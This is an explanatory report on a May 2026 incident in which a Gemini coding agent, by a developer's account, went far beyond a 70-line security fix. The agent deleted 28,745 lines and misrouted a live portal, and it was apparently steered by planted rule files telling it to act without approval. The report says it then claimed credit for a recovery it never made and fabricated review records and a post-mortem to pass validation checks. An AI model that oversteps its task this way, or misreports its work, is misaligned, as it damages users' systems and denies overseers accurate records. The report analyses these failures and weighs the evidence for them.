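# The May 2026 Gemini coding agent incident: 28,745 deleted lines, a 33-minute outage and invented records

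## How a coding agent can change a live service

The May 2026 Gemini coding agent incident is a software failure that one developer described on Reddit. The developer had asked a coding agent (a language model with tools that let it edit files, run commands and submit code by itself) for a security fix of about 70 lines. By the developer's account, the agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.5, deleted 28,745 lines of code and took a live internal administration site, the portal, offline for 33 minutes. The developer says the agent then took credit for a recovery it had not made and left records of reviews that never took place. *Incident 1673* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the event to 20 May 2026 and notes that Google had not independently verified it.

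A coding agent can do this kind of damage without breaking into anything, because it reaches a live service the same way a human programmer does. On many hosting platforms, that takes only a few steps.

### From a request to a live change

Suppose a programmer wants a website's login page to turn away people whose sessions have expired. The site's code is in a folder called a repository, and a version control program, nearly always Git, records the folder's history. The programmer types the request, and the agent first reads the parts of the project that seem relevant.

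The agent also reads any rule files, which are text files of standing instructions. Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* explains how these work in Antigravity, its family of tools for programming with coding agents. The rules for one project sit in a folder inside that project, and a global file covers everything the user works on. The guide's examples are harmless, such as following a certain code style, commenting the code and keeping new functions out of the main file. Google likens rules to system instructions, which govern a model's behaviour throughout a conversation. Because rule files are ordinary text files, any software that can write to the folder can add one. The developer says a third-party package did this, with rules that told the agent to act without approval.

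Next, in the sequence that Google teaches, the agent writes an implementation plan, and the user either presses a button to proceed or comments on the plan as they would on a shared document. The agent then edits the files. The user can review the edits line by line, reject them, or accept them all without looking. Finally, the agent tests its work and writes the summary that the user reads, a "walkthrough" of what it did and how it checked the result, sometimes with screenshots or a recording.

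Settings determine how often the agent stops for human input. During installation, the user picks one policy for running terminal commands and another for review. Google recommends an option named "Review-driven development" to new users. Other settings control how freely the agent may use commands and files.

Once the edits look right, the programmer or the agent saves them as a commit, a set of changes with a description and an identifier. Commits usually go onto a branch, a parallel copy of the code that keeps unfinished work out of the main copy. Either of them then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main copy. A colleague normally reads the differences and approves them or sends them back, which might take a few minutes for a 70-line fix. Even a hurried reviewer would find a very large deletion hard to miss, because GitHub, the site where many teams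 keep their code, shows the number of added and deleted lines on each pull request.

After the merge, people can drop out altogether. When Firebase (2024), Google's platform for building and hosting applications, introduced a service named App Hosting, it advertised that a merge was all a customer needed to put out a new version. The team chooses a "live branch", and each new commit on that branch sets off the following chain, as Firebase describes it:

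1. The repository's connection to Google Cloud notifies App Hosting of the commit.
2. A build starts. This is the automated process that turns code into a running version of a service.
3. The finished version starts up on Google's servers, at first with no visitors.
4. Once the platform has verified that the new version is healthy, it sends all visitors there at once. That is the default; there is no trial on a small share of traffic.

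None of these steps requires a person to act. The health check in the last step is useful because it can block a program that fails to start. Passing it is much weaker evidence that the login page works or that the site still has all the pages it had yesterday.

In a set-up like this, approving the pull request is the last human decision before the public sees the change. If the agent is allowed to merge its own pull requests, a typed instruction can change the live site without anyone reviewing the code, and a visitor is likely to be the first person to notice a mistake. Skipping review can be sensible on a test copy of a site, since reviews are slow and agents produce a lot of code, but it is risky on a live one. Engineers face pressure to take that risk. Fortune (2026) reported that companies had begun pushing them to produce more and more code with AI tools, often without proper oversight.

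Firebase's *Manage rollouts and releases* explains how teams that want a further safeguard can turn off automatic releases, start each release by hand, and list files whose changes should never trigger one.

Code can also reach the live site without a pull request. Firebase's *Alternative ways to deploy to App Hosting* describes how a programmer can send source code straight from a computer to App Hosting with no lasting connection to GitHub. An agent that may run terminal commands on that computer can in principle do the same. Mandatory review of pull requests therefore protects the live site only if the agent lacks permission to deploy in other ways.

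### The parts of the portal

By the developer's account the portal used four pieces of software, three of them Google's.

Next.js is a web framework, a ready-made structure on which programmers build sites in JavaScript. It can prepare pages in advance, or a server can assemble each page when a visitor asks for it, which is called server-side rendering (SSR). Firebase supports both methods. An administration site tends to need SSR because its pages show information that changes and differs from user to user. These pages load only if the program that assembles them is running and reachable.

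Cloud Run is the Google service that runs the program. It runs copies of a container, which is the program packaged with everything it needs, and starts more copies when visitors arrive and stops some when they leave. Cloud Build makes the container from the source code. Firebase Hosting receives each visitor's request and passes it to the right place.

Firebase's *Serve dynamic content and host microservices with Cloud Run* shows how a "rewrite", a few lines in a settings file named firebase.json, pairs a set of web addresses with the Cloud Run service that should answer them. Anyone who edits those lines and publishes the file with a single command can send every visitor somewhere else, while the original program keeps running but receives no visitors. The AI Incident Database entry attributes the 33-minute outage to a change in Firebase routing, which is consistent with a change to this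 kind of setting.

Google's *Class CloudRunRewrite* describes what happens when such a setting goes wrong. Firebase passes any error from Cloud Run on to the visitor, so requests for a deleted service get a 404, the standard "not found" error. An update that names a nonexistent service is supposed to fail, so a simple misspelling should never reach the public. Visitors could still be affected if an update names the wrong existing service, or if someone deletes the correct service afterwards.

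The size of a deletion has little to do with the severity of an outage. A programmer can delete thousands of unused lines without any visitor noticing, but one wrong word in a routing file can make a whole site unreachable.

Firebase App Hosting and the older Firebase Hosting are easy to confuse. App Hosting has a built-in process that automatically publishes merged changes to the live site. The rewrite in firebase.json belongs to Firebase Hosting, where teams can set up an equivalent process themselves, for instance by having Cloud Build publish the site after every merge.

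### Deleting code and deleting data

The usual first response to a bad release is a rollback, which returns the live service to an earlier working version. App Hosting offers two kinds. In an instant rollback, someone picks an earlier build from a menu and confirms, and Firebase restores the stored container with its original code and settings. Rebuilding from an earlier commit requires waiting for a build, but the old code then runs with current settings, which matters if, for example, a password for another service has since changed.

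Engineers can roll back a change without knowing what went wrong. Google Cloud says that when its own engineers receive an alert, they first stop the damage, often before they understand it. They then look for the underlying fault and write a post-mortem, a document that records the incident and assigns work to prevent another. People who were not there will later rely on that document, so a false one can do harm long after the site is back.

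Rolling back the service doesn't change the repository, so the deleted lines are still missing from its latest version. Restoring them is a separate step, but usually an easy one, because Git records a deletion as a new commit and keeps the earlier commits, which still contain the full text. Reversing the deletion takes one or two commands, whether it removed 70 lines or 28,745.

This protection covers only committed work. In *Antigravity deleted 1900 lines of code before committed to git*, a post on Google's forum for AI programmers, a user complained of losing work that had never been committed, which Git cannot restore. The post is short and angry and gives little detail. A person or an agent with enough permissions can also rewrite a repository's history and discard old commits, though this is much rarer and more deliberate than deleting files.

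Customer records, payments and uploaded files normally live in a database outside the repository, so restoring code with Git or rolling back a deployment does not recover them. Wodby, a hosting company, warns that returning to an older build does not restore data or reverse changes to a database's structure, and that the older program may not work with the current database. Without a backup, deleted data may be lost permanently. The AI Incident Database entry reports harm to code, routing and availability but does not mention lost data. If no data was lost, the 28,745 deleted lines indicate how far the agent strayed from its task but are a poor measure of what the developer permanently lost.

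### Gemini 3.5 and Antigravity in the week of 19 May 2026

Google announced Gemini 3.5 on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its yearly conference for programmers. The database lists the incident as happening the next day, so whatever model the developer used had been public for at most a couple of days.

Gemini 3.5 is a family of models, and Google released only one of them that day, 3.5 Flash, from the line it builds for speed. In its launch post, *Gemini 3.5*, Google called Flash its strongest model yet for coding and for work as an agent. It reported that Flash scored 76.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, and beat the earlier and larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also said that Flash could, "under supervision", reliably carry out multi-step coding tasks in Antigravity. Google was using the larger 3.5 Pro internally and expected to release it the next month. Willison (2026) noted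 in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* that Flash went straight to general availability, skipping the preview stage in which Google often tries out a new model.

Google's dated list of releases for programmers supports this (Google, 2026). It includes 3.5 Flash on 19 May and a smaller model, 3.5 Flash-Lite, on 21 July, but no 3.5 Pro up to 13 October, when Google released Gemini 4 Argon.

The AI Incident Database entry lists only "Gemini 3.5", without specifying which model. Flash is by far the most likely candidate, because it was the only Gemini 3.5 model available to outsiders that week. However, a user can be wrong about which model did what. In Antigravity, the user picks the main model from a menu, but specialised Gemini models handle background jobs such as indexing the code and operating a browser, as a reply in the forum thread *How can I know what model I'm actually using?* explains.

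The entry does not name the tool in which the agent ran either. Antigravity was the obvious choice for a Gemini user. Google had launched it in November 2025 and, at the same conference, split it into several products. Gergely (2026), in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reported that Google had removed 3.5 Flash from its older command-line tool, Gemini CLI, so people who worked in a terminal had to move to Antigravity's version. Google was also linking Antigravity more closely to its hosting business. The new desktop application came with a Firebase integration, according to Google's *Building the agentic future* (2026). However, other companies' tools could still reach the model through Google's programming interface, and Antigravity also ran models other than Gemini. Firebase lists Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-OSS among the choices.

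Gergely also mentioned many complaints that 3.5 Flash edited files without asking. There is no count of these complaints, and they were first impressions from a bad launch week for Antigravity, with bugs and quickly exhausted usage limits. But they show that other users, like the developer, found the new model too ready to act.

Nobody can now settle the matter by rerunning the request on the same model through Google's public interface, because Google retired 3.5 Flash there on 8 October 2026. Requests for 3.5 Flash now go automatically to its successor, 3.6 Flash.

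## What the developer says happened

The remaining source is the developer's own account, posted on r/Bard, a Reddit forum for users of Google's chatbot Gemini, formerly called Bard. The post went viral, and the AI Incident Database lists reports on it by The Register and Digital Trends. *Gemini Broke A Live Portal For 33 Minutes, Deleted 28,745 Code Lines* (Bondarev, 2026) summarised it for the cryptocurrency news site Yellow on 23 May, three days after the incident. *Gemini Deletes 30,000 Lines of Production Code in Autonomous AI Incident* (Löw, 2026) covered it for the trade site it-daily. Both articles retell the post, so they give one person's version of events.

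### The request and the pull request

The developer wanted the agent to close authentication gaps in some of the portal's "server actions". Bondarev says the job involved eight functions in three files, or roughly 70 changed lines.

A server action, in Next.js, is a function that runs on the server but that a page in the visitor's browser can call. Someone who works out how to call the function can do so without opening the page, so hiding a button doesn't protect the function behind it. Each function has to check for itself that the caller has logged in and has permission. On an administration site, a missing check might let an outsider edit other people's accounts. The usual repair is a few lines at the top of each function. The developer's estimate of 70 lines across eight functions is plausible, since it comes to about nine lines each.

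The agent opened a pull request that touched 340 files. It added about 400 lines and deleted 28,745.

| | Requested | In the pull request | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 3 | 340 | about 113 to 1 |
| Changed lines | about 70 | about 29,145 | about 416 to 1 |

At least 337 of the 340 files had nothing to do with the request. The additions alone were nearly six times the size of the whole job, and the agent deleted about 72 lines for every line it added. That ratio is odd even for an agent doing work outside its task. A programmer who restructures more of a project than needed normally replaces old code with new code, so the two counts are much closer.

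The agent also removed e-commerce template files, which are parts of a ready-made design for an online shop. The portal was not a shop, so these files were presumably left over from a template that the developer had started from, and deleting them may have been harmless. If the 28,745 deleted lines include these files, the number of lines that the portal needed could be much smaller, because templates can be long. Löw describes all 28,745 lines as working production code and mentions the template files as a further loss, while Bondarev lists the template files alongside the total without saying whether it includes them.

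The agent also added a migration script that nobody had asked for. A migration script changes a database's structure or converts its data from one form to another. Finding one in a security fix is more worrying than finding deleted files, because Git can't undo changes to a database. Neither article reports that the script ran.

Löw describes the task differently, as a large-scale refactoring (a reorganisation of existing code) in which the agent repeatedly ignored instructions to preserve the application's functionality.

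### The 33 minutes

The pull request was alarming, but the developer says a second commit did the worst damage. In it, the agent changed the Firebase routing to send the portal's traffic to a Cloud Run service that did not exist. Visitors got 404 errors for 33 minutes.

The developer gave times for the main events:

- **Minute 19:** the agent made a second commit.
- **Minute 21:** the developer cancelled a build.
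- **Minute 22:** the developer began a manual rollback.
- **Minute 33:** the portal was back.

These times are hard to reconcile. If the outage lasted 33 minutes and ended at minute 33, it began at minute zero, so a commit at minute 19 can't have caused it. If the clock started before the outage, say when the agent opened the pull request, and the commit did cause the outage, the portal was down for at most 14 minutes.

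Most of the difficulty disappears if the routing change came at or just before minute zero and the commit at minute 19 was the agent's attempt to repair it. The developer, who by then had little reason to trust the agent, cancelled the resulting build two minutes later and went back to an earlier version by hand. This reading would also explain why the agent later referred to a "recovery" build that the developer had cancelled. But "second commit" would then have to refer to different commits in the timeline and in the description of the routing fault. Confirming this reading would require the project's commit history.

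Once the developer decided to step in, they acted fast, cancelling the build and rolling back a minute later. Cancelling first made sense, because a build that finished during the rollback could have put the agent's version back on the live site.

The next 11 minutes are less clear. An instant rollback should be quicker, so the developer may have rebuilt the portal from an older commit. Browsers may have added to the delay if they had cached the error page. Firebase lets a site set how long browsers cache its 404 page, and the guide to these settings, *Configure Hosting behavior*, gives five minutes as an example.

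According to Löw, the version that went live contained none of the agent's changes. Rolling back was the safe choice, but it also removed any fixes the agent had made to the eight functions, and the portal came back with the security gaps that had prompted the request.

### How one wrong name took the portal down

The agent changed a rewrite rule in firebase.json, which pairs web addresses with a Cloud Run service. When a visitor requests one of those addresses, Firebase Hosting fetches the page from the service. The address in the browser doesn't change, as it would with a redirect, so the visitor can't see which program supplied the page.

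For a portal like the developer's, the rule might look like this (the names are invented):

```
"rewrites": [ {
  "source": "**",
  "run": {
    "serviceId": "admin-portal",
    "region": "us-central1"
  }
} ]
```

The two asterisks match every address on the site. The `run` block sends matching requests to Cloud Run, and `serviceId` is the name of the service that should answer them. Firebase says this is the name chosen when the service was deployed. Google Cloud's *Deploy container images to Cloud Run services* says service names can have at most 49 characters and must be unique within a region and project. If the rewrite doesn't specify a region, Hosting uses us-central1.

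Löw reports that the agent replaced the name in the portal's rule with one that was "syntactically valid but non-existent". If it had changed `admin-portal` to `admin-portal-prod`, for example, the outage would have unfolded roughly as follows.

1. The edited file is still correct as text. The quotation marks and brackets are in place, and the new name is short enough and made of permitted characters. A program that checks the file's format finds nothing wrong.
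2. A human reader may not notice anything either. Plenty of teams do have a service whose name ends in "prod", for production. The list of services that really exist is in the Google Cloud account, and the repository needn't contain a copy of it.
3. The portal's own code builds normally, since Next.js doesn't need to know the name of the service that will run it. Tests of that code would pass as well.
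4. Once the new rule is live, a visitor asks for a page, and Hosting works through a fixed order. It looks at reserved addresses first, then redirects, then files that exactly match the request, and only then rewrites.
5. The page has no matching file, because the server assembles it on request. The rewrite applies, and Hosting tries to pass the request to `admin-portal-prod`.
6. There is no such service, so the visitor gets a 404. Hosting doesn't try the old service instead, because the only line that pointed to it is gone.

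The order in step 4 means that part of the site might have kept working. Hosting serves static files before it applies the rewrites, and those files include images, style sheets and any pages that Next.js had built in advance. This would have helped little on an administration site, where the server builds the useful pages on request.

The old program probably kept working throughout the outage. A Cloud Run service has its own web address, separate from the one Firebase Hosting provides, so someone who knew that address could perhaps have kept using the portal. A monitoring system that checked only the program could also have shown it as healthy for the full 33 minutes.

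Names are especially easy for an agent to get wrong here because Google's tools treat unknown names differently. When a programmer deploys a program to Cloud Run under a name that doesn't exist yet, Google Cloud creates a service with that name. A rewrite doesn't create a service, so it needs one that already exists.

However, Firebase is supposed to reject a rewrite that points to a missing service, so if the developer's description is exactly right, the rule should never have gone live.

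The agent may have created the service and deleted it once the rule was live, or the name may have belonged to a real service that didn't contain the portal's pages and returned the 404s itself. A developer in the middle of an outage could easily describe either as a service that didn't exist. The deployment log would probably show which happened. In every version, a wrong name in one line caused the problem and visitors saw the same errors.

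Correcting the name may not be enough to undo the damage, because the agent had also changed the program. Firebase has an optional setting, `pinTag`, that ties each version of the routing to a particular version of the Cloud Run program, so that rolling back the routing also rolls back the program. Without it, a developer has to check that both have returned to the right version.

By the developer's account, the project included a file of notes for coding agents, memory.md, which warned against this very change. People don't usually write such a specific warning about a routing setting unless it has already caused them trouble, or nearly has. The information the agent needed was therefore in the project, but that doesn't show that the agent read it during this task. Even if it did, Firebase doesn't enforce notes in memory.md, and the developer says the project also contained the rule package's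 instructions to deploy without asking.

### The recovery message and the invented records

According to Bondarev, the agent wrote in a status message after the rollback that production had been restored and that traffic was going to the right place. As evidence, it cited a recovery build that the developer had cancelled.

A cancelled build never becomes a running version of a site, so this one can't have restored anything. Whether the rest of the message was false depends on when the agent wrote it. If the agent wrote it before minute 33, the portal was still down and the whole message was wrong. If the agent wrote it after minute 33, the portal was up and traffic was going to the right place because of the developer's rollback, so the message was wrong only about who had repaired the site. That error is harder to catch, because anyone who tested the message by opening the portal would have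 found it working.

If the agent had access to the project's accounts, it had better ways to check. The build's status would have shown the cancellation. Firebase also lets programmers look up the live site's current routing rules, which may differ from the ones in the repository. Neither article describes the agent checking either one.

The developer also found files in the repository that described events that had never happened. Three were consultation records, which presented the agent's changes as the outcome of reviews that had not taken place. Löw writes that the files made it look as though an internal governance process had approved the destructive changes.

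The agent also wrote a post-mortem which, according to both articles, helped make the changes look reviewed and approved. An honest one would have been useful, since there was a wrong service name, an unheeded warning and a manual rollback to record.

The developer could read the recovery message once and dismiss it, but files in a repository stay with the code. The next coding agent or a new colleague might well take these files as a reliable history of past decisions. The developer was in a good position to spot the fabrication because they had cancelled the build and done the rollback themselves. Someone who had been away that day would have had to compare the files with the build logs to find it.

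When the developer questioned the agent about the files, it admitted making them up. According to Löw, it said it had produced them to satisfy automated validation rules, which a project may require code to pass before deployment. Such a check can confirm that a review file exists, but it generally can't verify that the review took place. The explanation fits the files, although a language model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour.

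The developer says they have since moved to another coding tool.

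## How far the account can be trusted

Everything known about the incident comes from one Reddit user who posted under a pseudonym. Neither Bondarev nor Löw names the developer, the employer or the portal, and no public copy of the repository or its logs has been found. The incident probably happened roughly as the developer describes, but some of the details that made the story famous are less certain than the outage.

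### From Reddit to the news

Bondarev wrote on 23 May that several technology outlets had picked up the r/Bard post that week. If the incident happened on 20 May, the outage, the developer's search for a cause, the post and the press coverage all happened within about three days, which left reporters little time to check the story. Neither Bondarev nor Löw dates the outage, so 20 May could instead be the day of the post.

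The better-known outlets were careful at first. The Register and Digital Trends both opened with "A developer claims", according to the excerpts in the AI Incident Database. Bondarev also attributes most of the story to the developer, but the headline states as fact that Gemini broke the portal and lied about it.

Löw's *Gemini Deletes 30,000 Lines of Production Code in Autonomous AI Incident* lacks some of this caution. It presents the developer's own diagnosis, that a third-party package had planted rules in the project, as the result of "a post-incident analysis". Löw doesn't say who carried out the analysis, so a reader could easily assume it was a security team. The article also credits the portal's rollback to "administrators" and "human engineers", which would mean the outage had several witnesses. But the database entry credits the rollback to the developer, so the plural is probably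 loose writing.

Saha's *Gemini Outage Raises New Concerns Over AI in Production* cites only "reports" and mentions neither Reddit nor the rule package. Saha instead suggests a wrongly executed command or weak safeguards as possible causes.

Later, a user of Google's developer forum complained in *Gemini CLI Bug Report* that Gemini CLI, Google's older command-line tool, had deleted a folder. The user also cited the tool's "documented history" of deleting more than 30,000 lines of production code and writing fake recovery reports. This is almost certainly the portal incident. But neither Bondarev nor Löw names Gemini CLI, and it is unlikely to have been involved because Google had removed 3.5 Flash from it, according to Gergely. The reported number of deleted lines also grew, from 28,745 to "nearly 30,000" in The Register, 30,000 in Löw's headline and "30,000+" on the forum.

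Many pages describe the incident, but they all rely on one witness. The two reports in the database entry are based on the same Reddit post, so they can't corroborate each other.

### What Google had verified

The AI Incident Database entry contains one sentence on Google's position: "Google had not independently verified the incident."

The safest reading of this statement is that Google had not confirmed the incident when the editor, Daniel Atherton, prepared the entry. It doesn't mean that Google investigated and found nothing, or that Google disputed the story. "Independently verified" is also an odd phrase to use about Google. Newspapers say they have not independently verified a claim when they have only someone's word for it, but Google is hardly an independent party when the claim concerns its own model.

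Google doesn't appear to have said anything publicly about the incident since then, and the developer doesn't appear to have posted a later update.

Google did respond to an earlier complaint, saying that it was aware of the report and was investigating. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) concerns a user, identified as Tassos M, who reported in November 2025 that Antigravity had deleted an entire drive while clearing a project's cache. That entry links to the original Reddit post, unlike the entry on the portal.

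Google's silence about the portal is weak evidence for or against the developer's account. The post was pseudonymous and didn't identify the project, so Google's engineers had little to search for. The developer had also blamed a third-party package, which gave Google less reason to defend itself. Google hosted the portal, so with the developer's cooperation it could have checked much of what the developer reported.

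### Reasons to believe the developer

The account is unusually specific, down to the name of the notes file that warned against the routing change and the minute at which the developer cancelled a build. Someone inventing the story would not have needed this much detail, and each extra detail would give colleagues another claim they could contradict.

Most of the details also fit how Google's services work. The main exception is the rewrite to a missing service, which Firebase should have rejected, but an honest developer could easily have described that part loosely.

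Specific, technically fluent detail is weaker evidence than it used to be, because a language model can write a convincing incident report, with times and build states, in seconds. According to the developer, the agent did more or less that.

The details that add nothing to the story are more persuasive. Bondarev reports that some of the planted rules were in Vietnamese, with Turkish trigger phrases that looked copied from an unrelated template, and it is hard to see why anyone would make that up. A real npm package, antigravity-ide, partly matches the description, although it may not be the one the developer had. *pkg:antigravity ide* shows that it comes with Vietnamese instructions and a folder for agent rules. Its makers call it a "Mindset Installer" in a description reproduced in *antigravity-ide*, a listing by Socket, which scans packages for security risks. Socket counted only 143 downloads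 in a week, so a hoaxer would have needed either luck or knowledge of obscure packages to invent details that matched it.

The developer also reported that a package had planted hidden rules, a cause that partly clears the model. Someone who only wanted to embarrass Google would have left this out, because the post would have been simpler and more damaging without it. The detail makes the account more credible, but by less than it seems to, because it partly clears the developer as well. One commenter on the thread asked why anyone runs autonomous agents on live systems at all, and blaming hidden rules is a more comfortable answer than admitting to not watching the agent.

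### Reasons for caution

The main reason for caution is that outsiders have no record to inspect. By contrast, in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI had destroyed files after misreading a failed command. Gupta filed a public bug report under that name and attached what purports to be the complete session, so readers can see what Gupta typed and how the agent went wrong. A session log can be forged, but a long one is hard to forge without mistakes, and Google could compare it with its own records.

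The portal's developer may have had good reason to publish nothing similar. The agent's task was to close gaps in the portal's login checks, and the rollback restored the old code, so publishing the repository then could have shown strangers where to break in. An employer might also have forbidden it. Neither reason would rule out publishing a redacted log some months later, once the gaps were closed.

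It isn't clear where the developer's times came from. They are good evidence if they came from Google's build pages, but much weaker evidence if the developer copied any of them from the agent's files or asked an agent to reconstruct the sequence. The agent had put false records in the repository, including a post-mortem, which is where one would normally look for a minute-by-minute timeline. The developer could therefore have passed on wrong times without knowing it.

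Löw writes that several engineers on Reddit described similar experiences, in which AI tools solved a hard problem and later removed or altered critical files. These replies make the story more plausible, but they do little to confirm it because none of those engineers saw the portal go down.

### Where the versions disagree

Some of the disagreements below may be reporters' mistakes. Only the original post can show whether the developer contradicted themselves, so for now this report treats the disagreements as discrepancies between retellings.

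Bondarev describes the task as a small security fix of about 70 lines, while Löw describes it as a large-scale refactoring. This difference matters a lot for judging the agent. Changing 340 files may be a poor way to reorganise a whole project, but it is still an attempt at the task, whereas if the request covered three files, almost everything in the pull request was outside it.

The version in which the developer asked for a small fix is better supported. Bondarev gives exact counts for it, and the AI Incident Database entry, which lists reports by two other outlets, also describes the agent as going beyond "a requested authentication fix". Löw's article fits this version too, since Löw calls the deleted template files unrelated and says the migration script was outside the original scope. Löw may have described what the agent did as though the developer had asked for it. The developer's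 first message to the agent would settle the question.

The reports also do not make clear how much of the deleted code the portal was using. The Register, Bondarev and Löw all use the phrase "working production code", so they probably took it from the post or from one another. If the e-commerce template files were text and the agent deleted them in the same pull request, the 28,745 lines should include them, because GitHub's count covers all the text files in a pull request. But Bondarev calls them template "assets", and if these were mostly images, which count as changed files but have no lines, Löw could be right to treat them as a separate loss.

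Lock files, like template code, can make a deletion count misleading. Most JavaScript projects contain a lock file, which is an automatically generated list of the exact version of every package in use and can run to more than ten thousand lines. Deleting it is a nuisance, but a programmer can usually generate a new one with a single command.

A Next.js build normally fails if the remaining code tries to import a deleted file, so a successful build of the agent's version would mean that probably nothing left in the project depended on the missing files. It wouldn't prove that the files were useless, since the agent could have removed whole pages together with everything they relied on. Neither Bondarev nor Löw mentions a build that failed for this reason or a page that went missing, and both attribute the outage to routing. The portal could therefore probably run without a good part of the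 28,745 deleted lines, though the exact share is unknown.

Bondarev and Löw agree that the second commit started the outage, but by the developer's own times, that commit came only 14 minutes before the portal was restored, too late to have started a 33-minute outage. The routing change may also never have reached the live site if it depended on the build that was cancelled.

The second commit could still have caused an outage if the agent published the routing separately, without waiting for the build. That would explain how the portal broke despite the cancelled build, but not why it stayed down for 33 minutes. More likely, the fault went live with the first deployment and the second commit was a failed repair. This also fits one of the planted rules, which by Löw's account required the agent to retry failed deployments without consulting anyone.

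If the outage lasted less than half of the 33 minutes reported in headlines, what the agent did wrong would hardly change, but readers would have reason to doubt the developer's other numbers.

### The records that would settle it

The developer could clear up most of this with three records, and could black out the sensitive parts of each.

The commit history would show which files the agent deleted, whether the routing change was in the first or second commit, when the rule files were added to the project, and whether the consultation records are there. Its timestamps are less reliable, because Git takes them from the clock of the computer that makes the commit, and a user can set them to anything. GitHub keeps its own times for opening and merging a pull request, which are much harder to fake.

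The build log would list each build's source commit, start and finish times, and final status. These entries would confirm or refute the claim that the agent cited a cancelled build as proof of recovery, and show whether the version with 28,745 fewer lines had built successfully.

The hosting log would be the best evidence of how long the outage lasted. If the developer had switched on request logging, it would contain every 404 with its time, and on a busy site the first and last of them would mark the outage to within seconds. Google Cloud keeps ordinary logs for only 30 days by default, so those entries may have disappeared by late June 2026. Firebase Hosting's release history usually lasts longer. It lists when each version of the routing went live and which account published it, which should be enough to show whether the outage lasted 14 minutes or 33.

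## The view that the model was at fault

If the developer's account is broadly right, a 70-line security fix turned into an outage. The main possible causes are the model, the third-party rule package, the developer's own set-up and the design of Google's product, and more than one of them may have contributed. The AI Incident Database entry lists both Gemini 3.5 and third-party rule packs among the systems allegedly involved.

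The model is the obvious candidate for blame because it chose the edits. The request was narrow, and the project contained a note warning against the routing change. Neither Bondarev nor Löw reports a rule to delete shop templates or replace a correct service name. The rule package did include an instruction to act without approval, which can explain why the agent didn't stop but is a poor explanation of why it picked these edits.

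The routing change is especially hard to defend. Adding login checks to eight functions doesn't require changing the service that answers visitors, and the name already in the settings file worked.

On this view the model failed in three separate ways:

- It exceeded the task, by changing hundreds of files that had nothing to do with the login checks.
- It overrode a specific warning about the routing.
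- It guessed the name of a service instead of looking it up.

An agent can do any one of these without the others. For example, it can break a clear rule with a one-word edit, or rewrite half a project without touching anything its user had put off limits.

Developers complain about all three of these faults. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected logs of 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and used a language model to find where developers objected to what the agent had done. Of the 16,118 episodes they kept, 38.33% involved breaking an explicit instruction and 10.20% involved doing more than the developer had asked. They traced 11.11% to an agent acting before it had learned enough about the project. One episode can count in several categories. The percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. Only 39 of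 the sessions came from Gemini CLI.

### Exceeding the task

Researchers call the milder form of this "over-editing". Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured it on 400 Python functions averaging about ten lines each. They broke each working function in one or two places, so they knew the smallest repair was to undo the damage. They then measured the fraction of the function that a model changed and subtracted the fraction that the smallest repair would have changed. A score of 0.2 means roughly that the model rewrote an extra fifth of the function. They counted only repairs that passed the tests.

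One example needed only a one-line change, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Zhu and colleagues also repeated every task with a short added instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible.

| Model (reasoning version) | Extra editing, plain request | Extra editing, asked to keep the original |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.075 | 0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.145 | 0.077 |
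| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.258 | 0.152 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.395 | 0.226 |
| Average of all 50 model settings | 0.195 | 0.131 |

Google's models do not stand out here. They did more extra editing than Anthropic's best and less than OpenAI's.

They do stand out in a later study of whole projects. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) split 7,660 successful changes by 18 models into blocks of neighbouring lines. They removed one block at a time, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. They graded human developers' changes to the same projects in the same way.

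On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but most of the extra material was tests and documentation. Only about 11% of an agent's code blocks were unneeded. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the humans did, while three, Google's Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, left significantly more. Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task, compared with 0.34 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which solved almost the same share of the tasks.

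This is the best evidence that the Flash models are especially prone to unnecessary edits, and 3.6 Flash is the direct successor of the model that the developer probably used. The comparison with humans is shaky, because the average agent, which had done better than the humans, did worse than them on a stricter check that also looked at how the program behaved. The ranking of the models is more reliable. It held under several other ways of counting, and the same three Flash models stayed below the humans after Goel and colleagues allowed for differences between tasks.

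A habit of leaving one surplus block per task is hard to compare with deleting 28,745 lines because the scale is so different. The average change on SWE-bench Verified had between four and five blocks, including tests and documentation. The portal's pull request touched 340 files, so it had at least 340 blocks by the same count.

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) reports that agents can produce very large rewrites when researchers keep prompting them to improve code that is already sound. No model declined on the first turns. Before stopping, the model that changed the least had made changes totaling about eight times the size of the original code, and the one that changed the most had exceeded 30 times. Some agents deleted code they had added a few turns earlier. The portal case would closely resemble this if Löw is right that the developer asked for a large refactoring, but less so if the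 developer asked once for a small fix, which is more likely.

The portal's pull request was also unusually large compared with rejected fixes that agents had proposed on GitHub. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had turned down 46.41% of the agent fixes it examined. According to *VeeReview* (2026), the researchers randomly selected 306 of the unmerged pull requests and sorted them into 14 reasons for failure. Excluding cases where the agent produced no code, the median size of a rejected fix ranged from 81 to 293 changed lines, depending on the kind of reason. The portal's pull request changed about 29,145 lines, roughly 100 times the largest of those medians.

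Other samples have lower rejection rates. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed agent pull requests in popular projects, of which reviewers rejected 4,274, or 39%. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of humans'. The samples differ too much for these figures to show a trend. However, larger changes do seem consistently less likely to be accepted. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis that found this for every agent studied.

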